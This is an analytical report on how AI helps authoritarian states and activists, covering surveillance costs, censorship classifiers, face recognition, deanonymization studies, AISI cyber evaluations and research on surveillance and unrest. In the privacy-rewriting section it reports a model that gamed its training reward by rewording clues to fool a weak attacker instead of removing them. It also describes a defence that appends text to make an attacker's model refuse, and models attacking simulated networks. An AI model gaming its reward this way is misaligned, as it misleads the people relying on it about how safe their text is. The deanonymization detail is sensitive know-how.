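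Activists can do most of the text work on computers they already own. Developers can compress a model to about half a byte per weight with a modest loss of quality. At that size, a model with four billion weights takes up two gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop, and one with 30 billion takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming graphics card. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, from August 2025, runs in 16 gigabytes of memory.

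Speed depends mainly on how fast the machine can read its memory, because a standard model has to go through all its weights for each token it writes. A laptop that reads 100 gigabytes a second can therefore write at most

100 ÷ 2 = 50 tokens a second

with the smaller model. It could translate a 500-word leaflet in about 15 seconds. A gaming card that reads 1,000 gigabytes a second could run the larger model slightly faster than that. Whisper, an open speech-recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022, can transcribe interviews on the same laptop.

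A local model also keeps working during a blackout, though it can't send the leaflet to anyone. If the police seize the laptop, they may find the drafts and recordings on it.

### Which shortage matters most

Cevallos argues that autocrats have the advantage because activists lack money, training and up-to-date tools. He says activists often wait a year or more for the support they need to respond to a new technology. In a survey by CANVAS, which trains activists and runs the programme Cevallos helps to lead, 97.1 per cent of respondents wanted to learn more about using AI. This is weak evidence that activists lack training, because people already in touch with a training organisation are likely to want it. The survey also doesn't show that better AI skills would have changed the outcome of any protest.

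He is nevertheless right that training matters more than the low price of AI suggests. Suppose one trainer costs $50,000 a year and can teach and support 500 organisers. A movement of 10,000 organisers would need 20 trainers, costing $1 million a year. In the earlier example, the same organisers used only $36,500 worth of tokens.

That million could buy very different amounts of other things. The table assumes that a satellite terminal costs $500 plus $50 a month and that ten people share it.

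| Purchase | Price | What $1 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens from a cheap open model | 10 cents per million | 27 years of use by 10,000 organisers |
| Gaming cards for local AI | $2,500 each | 400 cards |
| Circumvention tools | 7 cents per user per month | A year for 1.2 million people |
| Private messaging, at Signal's average cost | 90 cents per user per year | A year for 1.1 million people |
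| Satellite internet | $1,100 per terminal in the first year | A year for 9,000 people |

The movement has little use for more chips but would benefit from money for circumvention, which gives large numbers of people access for less than a dollar each per year. The OTF dispute shows how easily that money can stop. For most of the year, a lack of this money is the movement's most important shortage.

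During an internet blackout, people mainly lack connectivity. Keeping one person online by satellite costs about 130 times as much as getting them past a filter, and someone also has to smuggle in the terminals beforehand. A long blackout hurts the government too, but a few days may be enough to break up a protest.

Safety is often what protest organisers lack most. Money can pay for a lawyer or a place to hide, but if using a satellite terminal can mean prison, many people won't switch one on even if it is free. An organiser who stays off the network to avoid arrest is as hard to reach as one whose connection the state has cut.

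## Controlled tests of how strong a model each task needs

The cost calculations assumed that a cheap model is good enough to read messages, posts and camera frames. If it isn't, a state has to pay for a better one or accept more mistakes. Opponents who use AI to hide or to secure their devices face the same choice. Researchers have tested models of different strengths on several of these tasks, but no study has tested the same models on all of them, so the ranking below is a judgement based on separate experiments.

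| Task | Side | Gain from a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a face to a register | State | None, because specialised software does it |
| Flagging forbidden posts | State | Little, especially if the censor has past decisions to train on |
| Removing personal clues from a text | Opponents | Little in use, though a stronger model helped to train the small one |
| Linking an anonymous account to a person | State | Some, mainly where clues are few or mistakes are costly |
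| Rechecking people a cheap test has flagged | State | Probably some, but untested |
| Finding flaws in software | Both | A lot, until open-weight models catch up |

### Faces

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests the specialised face-matching programs that police and border agencies buy, using large sets of photographs. In 2019 NIST found that with good portraits and a register of 12 million people, the most accurate programs failed to rank the right person first in about 0.1 per cent of searches. Most of those failures came from long-term ageing, facial injuries or poor pictures.

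The newest results come from companies' own publicity. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reports that it came first in NIST's latest test of searches through mugshots of 12 million people, and that its errors on border photographs fell by more than 40 per cent from its 2025 entry. It doesn't give the error rates. A fall from 1 per cent to 0.6 per cent would matter far more at a busy border than a fall from 0.1 per cent to 0.06 per cent.

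ROC (2025), an American competitor, says its program searched 12 million faces in 1.45 seconds on modest hardware. That is easy to believe. If each template has 512 numbers, comparing two of them takes about 1,024 operations, so a full search takes

12 million × 1,024 = 1.2 × 10¹⁰ operations,

which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. At ROC's speed, one machine could make nearly 60,000 searches a day, enough for the checkpoint in the earlier example that scanned 50,000 people.

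Using more computing power to prepare the template improves accuracy. NIST (2020) noted that one version of the Japanese company NEC's program prepared templates much faster than another but missed twenty times as many people. Even the slower version has to process each face only once.

The 0.1 per cent figure is too optimistic for street cameras because it comes from portraits, in which people look at the lens. It also applies to searches in which the program lists the closest faces, however weak the match, and an officer chooses among them. A system that raises alarms automatically needs a minimum score. In at least 5 per cent of the images in the 2019 test, the right person often came first but with a weak score, so a strict minimum would lose many of those matches. A better language model wouldn't help with this, though changing the camera angle would.

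### Forbidden posts

Few researchers have tested models on posts that governments censored. In *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing*, Yadav, Liu and colleagues (2025) used English-language tweets from 2011 to 2020 that were censored in Germany, France, India, Turkey or Russia. They had nearly 40,000 from Germany but fewer than 5,000 from Russia. They trained small models on part of the collection and tested how well they predicted the censorship of the rest.

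They scored the models by F1, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are forbidden, and recall is the share of forbidden posts that the model flags. If precision is *P* and recall is *R*, then

F1 = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*),

so a model can't score well just by flagging everything. Two models with a billion weights each scored about 93 out of 100. RoBERTa, which has about an eighth as many, scored 90. The smallest model scored 71 and caught almost none of the tweets censored in India or Russia, the countries with the fewest examples.

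GPT-4o, a far larger model that had no training on the tweets, averaged about 53. The comparison isn't fair, since GPT-4o worked on a smaller sample and had to guess each country's rules. But a censor could give a small model the same advantage by training it on records of its own decisions. The small models' scores may also be too high, because the original sample included retweets, and some test posts may have been near-copies of posts in the training set.

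Ze, Hu and Prodani (2025), in *A Classification System Approach in Predicting Chinese Censorship*, ran a similar test on 274,356 posts from 2012 on Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site. Censors had removed 9,755 of them. A model that considered only the most suspicious word in each post ranked a censored post above an uncensored one 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. BERT, a language model from 2018 that runs on a laptop, reached 94 per cent after training on the posts. On a version of F1, however, BERT scored 0.733 and a simple method based on word statistics scored 0.744. For this task, labelled examples like those in the leaked Chinese dataset appear to matter more than a large model.

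When a new scandal breaks, the censor has no past decisions about it, so he has to give a general model a written rule. Two experiments on the social network Bluesky tested how well this works, though their rules covered abuse, violence and sexual material rather than politics.

*Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven models detect rude, intolerant and threatening posts. Three were open-weight models, each small enough to run on a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory, and four were the company-run GPT-5, GPT-4o, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The open models caught 81 to 97 per cent of the offending posts, and the company-run models caught 72 to 98 per cent. The open models correctly passed 91 to 100 per cent of harmless posts, compared with 93 to 99 per cent for the company-run models.

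These were relatively easy posts, on which Bluesky's moderators and both researchers agreed. Across all the posts in the rudeness test, people agreed with one another 83 to 92 per cent of the time, and the models agreed with Bluesky 84 to 91 per cent of the time. A stronger model can't do much better than that when people disagree about what the rule means.

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, labelled 4,000 posts by hand, including their pictures. A thousand of these were a random sample, and only about 27 of them broke the rules. On the random sample, the open-weight Gemma 4, with 31 billion weights, scored an F1 of 0.52, compared with 0.60 for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.41 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system. Gemma and Gemini both caught about two-thirds of the offending posts. Gemini scored higher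 only because it raised about ten fewer false alarms, a difference too small to be strong evidence that it is the better model. Neither Gemini 3.5 Flash nor GPT-5.6 Terra is among the strongest models now available, so the test doesn't show how well the strongest would do.

Good instructions mattered at least as much as the choice between Gemma and Gemini. Giving the models detailed rules instead of short labels roughly halved the number of posts they flagged and raised F1 by up to 25 per cent. Ready-made safety filters did badly. Llama Guard, which Meta built from one of its general models to screen chatbot conversations, scored 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the general model. Giving Llama Guard Bluesky's rules raised its score only to 0.24. A censor who downloaded a filter like Qwen3Guard would therefore probably have to retrain it, since giving it new rules may not be enough.

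The same experiment suggests that the earlier estimate of 116 chips for a platform with a billion posts a day was too low for a platform full of pictures. Gemma handled about 49 posts a minute on one H200, a newer relative of the H100. At that speed the platform would need

1 billion ÷ (49 × 60 × 24) = about 14,000 chips.

Gemma is nearly eight times the size of the model in the earlier estimate. It also had to process the pictures and about 3,000 words of rules, then reason before answering. The researchers weren't trying to run it as efficiently as possible, so a company could probably manage with far fewer. If a simpler check cleared 95 per cent of the posts first, even Gemma at this speed would need only about 700.

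A frontier company's prices could deter a censor here. Running Gemini on the 4,000 posts cost up to $49, or 1.2 cents each. At that rate, a billion posts a day would cost about $4.5 billion a year, and the censor might get slightly fewer false alarms in return.

### Anonymous accounts

Many people criticise their government under false names. The state can sometimes order the platform or internet provider to identify them, but if the company is abroad and refuses, the state has only their writing to identify them from.

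Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested how well AI can identify people from their online posts. They started with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each person's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent that could search the web then used each summary to try to identify the person. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so trying to identify 50,000 accounts would cost at most $200,000.

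These users were easier to find than most dissidents would be, since they had never tried to hide. The researchers also tested the agent on 33 transcripts of interviews with scientists whose identities Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had partly concealed. As far as the researchers could tell, the agent identified nine people correctly and two incorrectly. The scientists had been talking about their own past research, which is an unusually good clue to someone's identity.

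In a larger test, Lermen and colleagues took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among 89,000 Hacker News accounts. One model summarised each account, and another turned the summary into a list of numbers. A search then found the 100 accounts closest to each profile. A cheap model picked one of the hundred, and GPT-5.2, a stronger model, checked that choice. The next table shows the share of people each method found when the researchers required 90 or 99 per cent of its answers to be right.

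| Method | Found, with 90% of answers right | Found, with 99% right |
|---|---|---|
| Older method without language models | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Similarity search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search, then models with low reasoning effort in the final check | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| Search, then models with high reasoning effort in the final check | 54.2% | 45.1% |

In this test, letting GPT-5.2 reason for longer helped only when the researchers would accept almost no mistakes. A police force willing to question one wrong person for every nine right ones would gain nothing from it. But in a test with thinner clues, which used only people's opinions of films, longer reasoning raised the share of people found from 5.2 to 8.5 per cent even at that looser standard.

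The study varied how long the model reasoned, but not its size or whether its weights were open. It therefore doesn't show that the task needs a frontier model. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, and open-weight models trail the frontier by less than a year, so one of them could probably do the checking now.

The amount someone writes may affect their chance of being identified more than the choice of model does. In the film test, people were identified 3.1 per cent of the time when their two sets of posts had one film in common, and 48.1 per cent of the time when they had ten or more. Opening new accounts often is safer than using one for years, though a well-known account also helps people learn whom to trust.

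### Hiding the clues with AI

Someone who can't write less can have a model rewrite the text before posting it. "After my night shift at the port hospital" might become "after work". Companies have run the best models for this, so they would see the original text.

Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *GRASP*, trained a model with eight billion weights to do the rewriting on the user's own machine. They began with examples that GPT-4o had produced, then had the small model practise. For each text it wrote several versions, and a frozen copy of itself tried to guess eight traits of the author, such as age, occupation and place of birth. Versions that hid more earned a higher reward. The privacy part of that reward was

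α × (share of traits hidden) + β × (1 − average confidence of the remaining guesses),

where α and β add up to one. If both are 0.5, and the attacker still guesses two of the eight traits with an average confidence of 60 per cent, the reward is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.575. A second part of the reward measured whether the text still made sense. A version also failed outright if it lost too much of its meaning, or was less than half or more than twice the length of the original.

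An earlier version of the training penalized the small model only when the attacker guessed correctly. The model learned to leave a clue in the text but reword it so that the attacker guessed wrong. A stronger attacker, the large model GLM-5, still guessed correctly. When the training penalized the small model for any confident guess by the attacker, right or wrong, it started to delete the clues. So an activist who tests a rewritten text against a weak model on a laptop may think the text is safe when the police could identify the clues with a stronger model.

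The finished model matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3 at rewriting texts when the researchers weighed privacy against readability, and it removed more private information. It cost about 1 per cent as much to run as GPT-4o. The texts were comments by invented people, so real dissidents may give themselves away in ways that the training didn't cover. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 were their makers' cheaper models, so they were a modest standard to beat.

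*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) describes a defense that rewrites text to remove clues and also adds an ending that makes the attacker's model refuse to answer. On open models, the two together cut the accuracy of guesses from about 50 per cent to below 5. To find the right ending, the defender needs the model's internal scores for each possible next word. Companies generally don't give these out in full, so only the rewriting works against a closed model. A state therefore benefits here from having a private model, though it doesn't need to be an especially good one. The police could also delete the odd-looking ending before running the model again.

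### A test that is 99 per cent accurate

Suppose that a country has 50 million adults, of whom 50,000 organise opposition to the government. A cheap model reads something about every adult. It catches 99 per cent of the organisers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else:

50,000 × 99% = 49,500 organisers

49,950,000 × 1% = 499,500 other people.

The model flags 549,000 people, of whom only 9 per cent are organisers. If an officer spent one day on each person flagged, the work would occupy about 2,400 officers for a year and cost about $48 million at the salaries used earlier.

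The state could instead have a strong model check them first. If it reads 100,000 tokens about each person, which is about 100 days of messages in the report's opening example, and costs $5 per million tokens, the bill is

549,000 × 100,000 × $5 ÷ 1 million = $274,500.

How much this helps depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose the strong model confirms 95 per cent of the organisers and wrongly confirms 5 per cent of the others. The list then has about 72,000 people, of whom 65 per cent are organisers. But some of the others are journalists, relatives of organisers, or people who complain a lot, and the strong model may also mistake them for organisers. If it wrongly confirms 30 per cent of the others, the list grows to nearly 200,000 people, of whom only 24 per cent are organisers. No public experiment has measured how often two models make the same mistakes when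 identifying real political organisers.

The first test is also harder to build than it sounds. An error rate of 1 per cent per person is far stricter than 1 per cent per message. If the model wrongly flags one harmless message in a hundred, and the mistakes are independent, someone who sends 40 messages has a

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 33 per cent

chance of being flagged on the first day. To flag only 1 per cent of innocent people over a whole year, the model could make a mistake on fewer than one message in a million. In the Bluesky experiment, Gemma wrongly flagged roughly 2.5 per cent of harmless random posts and Gemini roughly 1.5 per cent. The state would have to judge people on many messages together, which takes more tokens and gives a better model more to work with.

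The state could also accept missing most of the organisers, because catching some of them might be enough to frighten the rest. Lermen and colleagues found that even if only one in 10,000 anonymous accounts had a match, their method could still find about 9 per cent of the matches, and nine in ten of its answers would be correct. Identifying organisers is a different task, but if these rates carried over, the state would catch 4,500 of the 50,000 organisers and wrongly accuse 500 people.

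None of this requires a frontier data centre. The second check uses 55 billion tokens, about as many as Fireworks, which hosts open models, handles in two minutes. Having the strong model read 100,000 tokens about every adult would cost $25 million and use about as many tokens as Fireworks handles in three hours. The state needs access to a good model, which it can rent or download, but it doesn't need to control the chips that trained it. If it fears losing access to a rented model, it can use an open-weight one, though that model will be several months behind.

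### Breaking into systems and protecting them

Finding flaws in software is the task where the newest models have the clearest advantage. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well models can attack computer systems. Its results from July 2026 are in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

AISI first gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones that take an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open Chinese model, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

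AISI also built simulated company networks and let the models attack them without human help. One, called "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier for cyber tasks.

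AISI estimates from these results that the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The estimate from the simulated networks is weaker because there were few of them. The networks had no defenders watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds on them might not succeed against a well-run company.

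The lag may already be longer for the hardest work. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and AISI warns that its estimate can't predict when open models will match them. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model from China's Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, which averaged 76.2 per cent on a test of turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks.

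Price isn't much of an obstacle for attackers. At list prices, a full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But more runs don't necessarily make up for a weaker model. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then got stuck, despite having the same token limit.

Defenders may need models as good as the attackers', because someone who checks a program with a weaker model may fix everything it finds and still leave a flaw that a stronger model would find in an afternoon. Defenders do have some advantages, since they have the original code, can check every change before releasing it, and can fix a mistake permanently. But they can't fix a flaw until they find it, and an attacker needs just one that they missed.

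A protest movement can't check the millions of lines of code in its members' phones, but it mostly doesn't have to, because an organiser's phone runs the same operating system and browser as a banker's or a minister's. When Google or Apple fixes a flaw to protect its customers, the organiser gets the same fix for free. If those companies use the strongest models to look for flaws, the movement benefits from frontier AI without having its own. Downloadable models lag the newest ones by four to seven months, so the companies then have that long to find and fix flaws before anyone can download a model capable of finding them.

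That time is useful only if the fix reaches the phone. Suppose 15 per cent of a movement's 10,000 organisers have old phones that no longer get updates. Those 1,500 people stay exposed however quickly the company fixes the flaw, and an attacker who breaks into one phone can read the group chats on it. A shutdown also stops updates from arriving.

Software that only activists use is less well protected. A circumvention tool or an exiled newspaper's website may have two or three people maintaining it, and no large company has a reason to check it for them. These groups would benefit most from a strong model of their own. But if the companies that make closed models offer their strongest cyber models first to large software firms and government agencies, small groups have to wait for an open-weight model of the same strength, which the police can also download the day it is released.

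Restricting access to a strong model can protect people only from governments that are denied it. An agency that receives the model to defend its own networks can also use it to look for flaws in its opponents' software and keep any it finds secret, so the company that could fix them may not know they exist.

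## Statistical studies of whether AI surveillance prevents unrest

Surveillance software can do well on tests without preventing protests. Researchers study whether it prevents them by comparing places and years in which governments had more surveillance technology with those in which they had less. The most detailed research covers China in the 2010s, so the technology studied is much older than today's language models.

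Most of the evidence is about protests. A regime with fewer protests may not last longer, and one that lasts a long time may still be possible to remove.

### Face recognition in Chinese cities

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (*AI-tocracy*, 2023) searched almost three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from companies that make face recognition software. They found 28,023 purchases by the police and other public security bodies. To measure unrest, they used GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports, which lists 9,267 local protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They matched the purchases with the unrest by quarter across 344 prefectures, administrative areas below the province.

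When unrest in a prefecture rose by about 18 events (one standard deviation), the police bought roughly 0.7 more face recognition contracts in the next quarter (0.2 standard deviations). They also bought more cameras. A year after buying the software, they hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks.

The effect of the technology is hard to measure because the police buy it where people are already protesting, and unrest in one quarter tends to continue into the next. A simple comparison could therefore make face recognition look like a cause of unrest. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which police purchases don't affect. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm over one city can affect whether its residents join in. An algorithm chose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures and their combinations.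 The researchers then tested whether weather that favours protest led to less unrest where the police already had more face recognition.

In simplified form, their equation is

unrest = *a* × AI + *b* × weather + *c* × AI × weather,

plus terms for lasting differences between prefectures and for changes that affected the whole country. "AI" is the stock of police contracts up to the previous quarter, and every quantity is in standard deviations. They estimated *b* at 0.92 and *c* at −0.23. In a prefecture with an average stock, weather one standard deviation more favourable to protest therefore raised unrest by 0.92. With one standard deviation more AI, it raised unrest by 0.92 − 0.23 = 0.69, a quarter less. When they measured AI and cameras together, the reduction was more than half. Cameras alone had no detectable effect, which makes sense if nobody was analysing the footage.

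Face recognition bought by hospitals, schools and public banks had no clear effect on unrest, so the result for police purchases probably doesn't just reflect modern, well-run local government. But the size of the police effect is uncertain, since the standard error with all the controls included implies a 95 per cent range from about 2 to 54 per cent. Also, only the weather in this design is close to random. The police chose where to buy, and a city that buys face recognition after a riot may recruit informers in the same month.

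Prefectures with more technology also did not necessarily have less unrest overall. In the version with cameras, *a* was positive (0.25), so in average weather a larger stock went with more unrest. The equation predicts that a larger stock goes with less unrest only when the weather is at least 0.4 standard deviations more favourable to protest than usual. The most likely reason is that police buy the technology where unrest is already common. The study shows that the technology dampened sudden flare-ups, but it does not show that the technology made cities calm.

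GDELT also depends on journalists, so if the police keep a protest out of the news, the data look the same as if it had never happened. Beraja and colleagues argue that Chinese censors have generally not targeted news of local unrest, and they found very similar levels of unrest in counts from other sources, such as Radio Free Asia.

The police achieved all this without a language model, since the contracts end in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. A 2018 contract in Heilongjiang province called for a face recognition system covering at least 30 million people. At the 25 billion operations per face used earlier, one modern data-centre chip could prepare all their templates in half an hour, or in about ten hours if the software uses the chip inefficiently. Analysing live video takes far more chips, but it doesn't need a frontier model either. The data can't show whether a newer model would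 have reduced unrest further.

### From surveillance to arrests

Face recognition was a late addition to the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that China's central government approved in 2001. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) studied how the system changed the way local governments treat their citizens.

In Xu's theory, some opponents of a dictator are radicals, who are likely to organise a protest, and others are moderates, who might join one. A ruler who can't tell them apart can keep the moderates at home by paying for public services that everyone gets, such as clinics. If surveillance identifies the radicals, arresting them is cheaper. Better surveillance should therefore lead to more arrests and worse public services.

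Counties completed the system at different times, so Xu could compare changes in those that had it with changes over the same period in those that did not. Suppose that political arrests rise from 4 to 9 in a county that gets the system, and from 4 to 6 in one that doesn't. The estimated effect is

(9 − 4) − (6 − 4) = 3 arrests,

because the county without the system shows what would probably have happened anyway. These figures are invented, but the real ones went in the direction that Xu's theory predicts. The system increased spending on public security and the number of political prisoners, and reduced welfare provision and investment in agriculture.

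The comparison would be misleading if the ministry sent the system first to counties where it expected trouble. To address this, Xu controlled for earlier levels of repression and matched similar counties, and the results held. Some of the extra security spending may be the cost of running the system. The rise in political prisoners is stronger evidence of increased repression, but it doesn't show that the police arrested the people most likely to organise a protest, or that protests fell.

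Much of the technology was basic. The project's first phase consisted mainly of population databases, identity tracking and tools for monitoring the internet. The second phase added street cameras, and face recognition came later.

Xu's later work finds that surveillance by informers and digital surveillance both deter political participation, according to Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022). It combines an experiment, a national survey and the aftermath of the 2015 explosion in Tianjin. Xu expects digital surveillance to spread without much resistance because people find it less intrusive.

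Whether surveillance prevents unrest may depend on what people know about it. For *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) ran two survey experiments with over 2,000 people in China. They asked about four increasingly intrusive measures, starting with cameras in public places, and told some respondents how the state uses such tools for control. They argue that people weigh the benefits against the risks, and may accept one measure but reject another when the risks become more obvious. In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, they argue that surveillance makes people follow everyday rules, but less so as they get used to it. If they are right, a study covering only the first few years after installation will overestimate the lasting effect. People who fear surveillance may not tell a researcher what they think of it, which is a weakness of all the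 surveys.

### Sales to other governments

Chinese companies that won a police contract after local unrest had released about ten more software products two years later, an increase of 49 per cent, and were more likely to start exporting. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) counts 1,636 export deals between 2008 and 2021, with sellers from 36 countries and buyers in 136. China made 250 of these deals and the United States 215. The table shows the average number of deals per importing country among the hundred largest economies.

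| Seller | Strong democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Strong democracies bought more surveillance AI in total, but autocracies and weak democracies bought more relative to their purchases of other advanced technology, such as robots. They got about a quarter of their surveillance AI from China, compared with 9 per cent for strong democracies.

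Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy AI surveillance technology from China in years of unrest. Their purchases didn't rise in the years before, and they didn't buy more of other advanced technology, which suggests that the unrest caused the purchases. Their political institutions deteriorated at the same time, but the technology may not have been the cause, because a frightened government may buy cameras and close newspapers in the same year. The count of purchases also gives a security system for one bridge the same weight as a network covering a capital city.

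A government doesn't have to be technologically advanced to use such tools. Daminov (2024), in *When do authoritarian regimes use digital technologies for covert repression?*, compared 83 non-democratic regimes and found that some technologically weak ones used covert digital repression considerably more than some advanced ones.

### Where to set the alarm

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that AI can't give rulers the control they hope for. A system that scores people for political risk needs a threshold above which the police act. The police will miss real opponents if the threshold is high, but if it is low they will punish loyal citizens, who then have a reason to turn against the regime. Opponents are so rare that even an accurate system flags mostly innocent people, as in the earlier calculation. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect governments that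 fear unrest to tighten control, then loosen it abruptly after a backlash. They call this cycle "threshold whiplash".

The main example is China's zero-Covid policy, under which officials used health codes and lockdowns to control people's movements for nearly three years. Protests broke out in several cities in November 2022, and the government dropped many of the restrictions on 7 December. The police also detained or pressured some of the protesters.

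This is weak evidence for a cycle in political surveillance, because the health codes were meant to measure infection risk, not disloyalty, and the government was also under economic strain. Officials in Zhengzhou did turn bank depositors' codes red, but they chose the people themselves, so a badly set threshold was not the cause. Xinjiang is a better test, because the police platform there did flag people as political risks. The authorities sent most of the people it flagged in one week of 2017 to camps, and no public backlash forced a quick reversal. False alarms seem to do a ruler much less harm when they fall on a minority that has few ways to resist.

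Better AI could reduce the problem, because a better system can make fewer mistakes even if opponents stay rare. Anastasopoulos and Lian are therefore only partly right when they say that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events.

Suppose that a model scores each of a person's records, and that organisers score one standard deviation higher than other people on average. The scores contain random errors, which partly cancel out when the model combines many records. But some errors repeat. A journalist who interviews organisers, for example, looks suspicious in her calls, her messages and her movements. If the errors in any two records have a correlation of 0.1, combining *n* records separates organisers from other people by

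*d* = 1 ÷ √(0.1 + 0.9 ÷ *n*)

standard deviations. The next table assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that the police set the threshold to catch 90 per cent of organisers.

| Records per person | Separation (*d*) | Other people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 61% |
| 10 | 2.29 | 16% |
| 100 | 3.03 | 4.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.15 | 3.1% |
| Unlimited | 3.16 | 3.0% |

Going from 100 records to 1,000 takes ten times as much compute but barely reduces the false alarms. A better model that separated the two groups by 1.5 standard deviations on each record would cut the share in the last row from 3 per cent to about 0.03 per cent. In a country of 50 million adults, that means roughly 13,000 false alarms instead of 1.5 million.

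So better models could greatly reduce the problem, but they can't remove it while some innocent people leave the same records as organisers. Organisers also adapt. If the police start looking for people who switch off their phones before a protest, organisers can leave their phones on at home, and the police lose that clue.

Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at identifying people the state already knows about. This is much easier than predicting which of millions of strangers will cause trouble. Face recognition is mostly used to identify known people, so their argument is compatible with the finding that it reduced unrest in Chinese prefectures.

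### What fear hides

To train a model to predict disloyalty, the state needs examples of people whose real opinions it knows. These are hard to get because frightened people pretend to be loyal, which Anastasopoulos and Lian call "preference falsification," a term from the economist Timur Kuran. A model trained on these people's public statements learns what they say out of fear instead of their real opinions.

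Xu argues that digital surveillance reduces this problem, while Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that it makes people hide more of what they think. Both can be right, because rulers need more than one kind of information. Phone and bank records can show who met a known organiser, even if everyone involved praises the government. They are much less useful for estimating how many people would join a protest if they saw others doing so. If 40 per cent would join but only 2 per cent dare to say so, a ruler who is good at catching organisers may still not expect a large protest.

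Censorship also leaves a government less informed. Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, point out that a central government that silences all criticism comes to depend on reports from regional officials and the security services, who have their own interests. The Chinese government has therefore left some criticism online and concentrated on removing posts that could lead to collective action. More computing power wouldn't make local officials report problems that could get them fired.

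Arrests can also change the opinions the ruler wants to measure. Karpa and colleagues cite research on Saudi Arabia in which jailed online activists criticised the government less after their release, but their followers became more hostile to the government and mobilised more. A system that tracked only the activists' criticism would count the arrests as a success.

### Protests, survival and permanence

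*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) compared many countries to test how digital repression relates to protest and, separately, to how long dictatorships last. Its measure of digital repression includes censorship and internet shutdowns as well as surveillance. Dictatorships that used more digital repression had a lower risk of protest. They also used more torture and imprisonment, so digital tools seem to have supported violence instead of replacing it. The link between digital repression and longer rule was small and statistically insignificant.

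That doesn't mean there is no link, because regimes fall too rarely for such a study to detect a modest one. Suppose that 80 dictatorships each have a 3 per cent chance of falling every year, and that surveillance cuts this by a quarter in half of them. Over ten years, about

40 × 10 × 3% = 12

regimes without the technology would fall, and nine with it. Chance alone would typically shift the difference between the two groups by four or five, so a real reduction of a quarter would be invisible. The Chinese studies can't help, because the same party ruled every prefecture and county throughout.

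Protest counts may also become a worse guide to repression as technology improves, because a low count can mean either that people are content or that the government stopped protests before they started. *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2022) describes a game-theory model in which better digital technology leads authoritarian governments to do more of this prevention. *Surveillance of Repression* (Andirin, Neggers and colleagues, 2022) used security alerts that warn of coming protests to measure prevention separately from crackdowns on protests that do take place. It found that extra government resources increased prevention but not crackdowns.

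A regime can also survive without preventing protests. After the protests that began in 2022, Iran installed cameras to detect women without headscarves, but people protested in all 31 provinces in January 2026. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived through extreme violence that may have killed more than 30,000 people.

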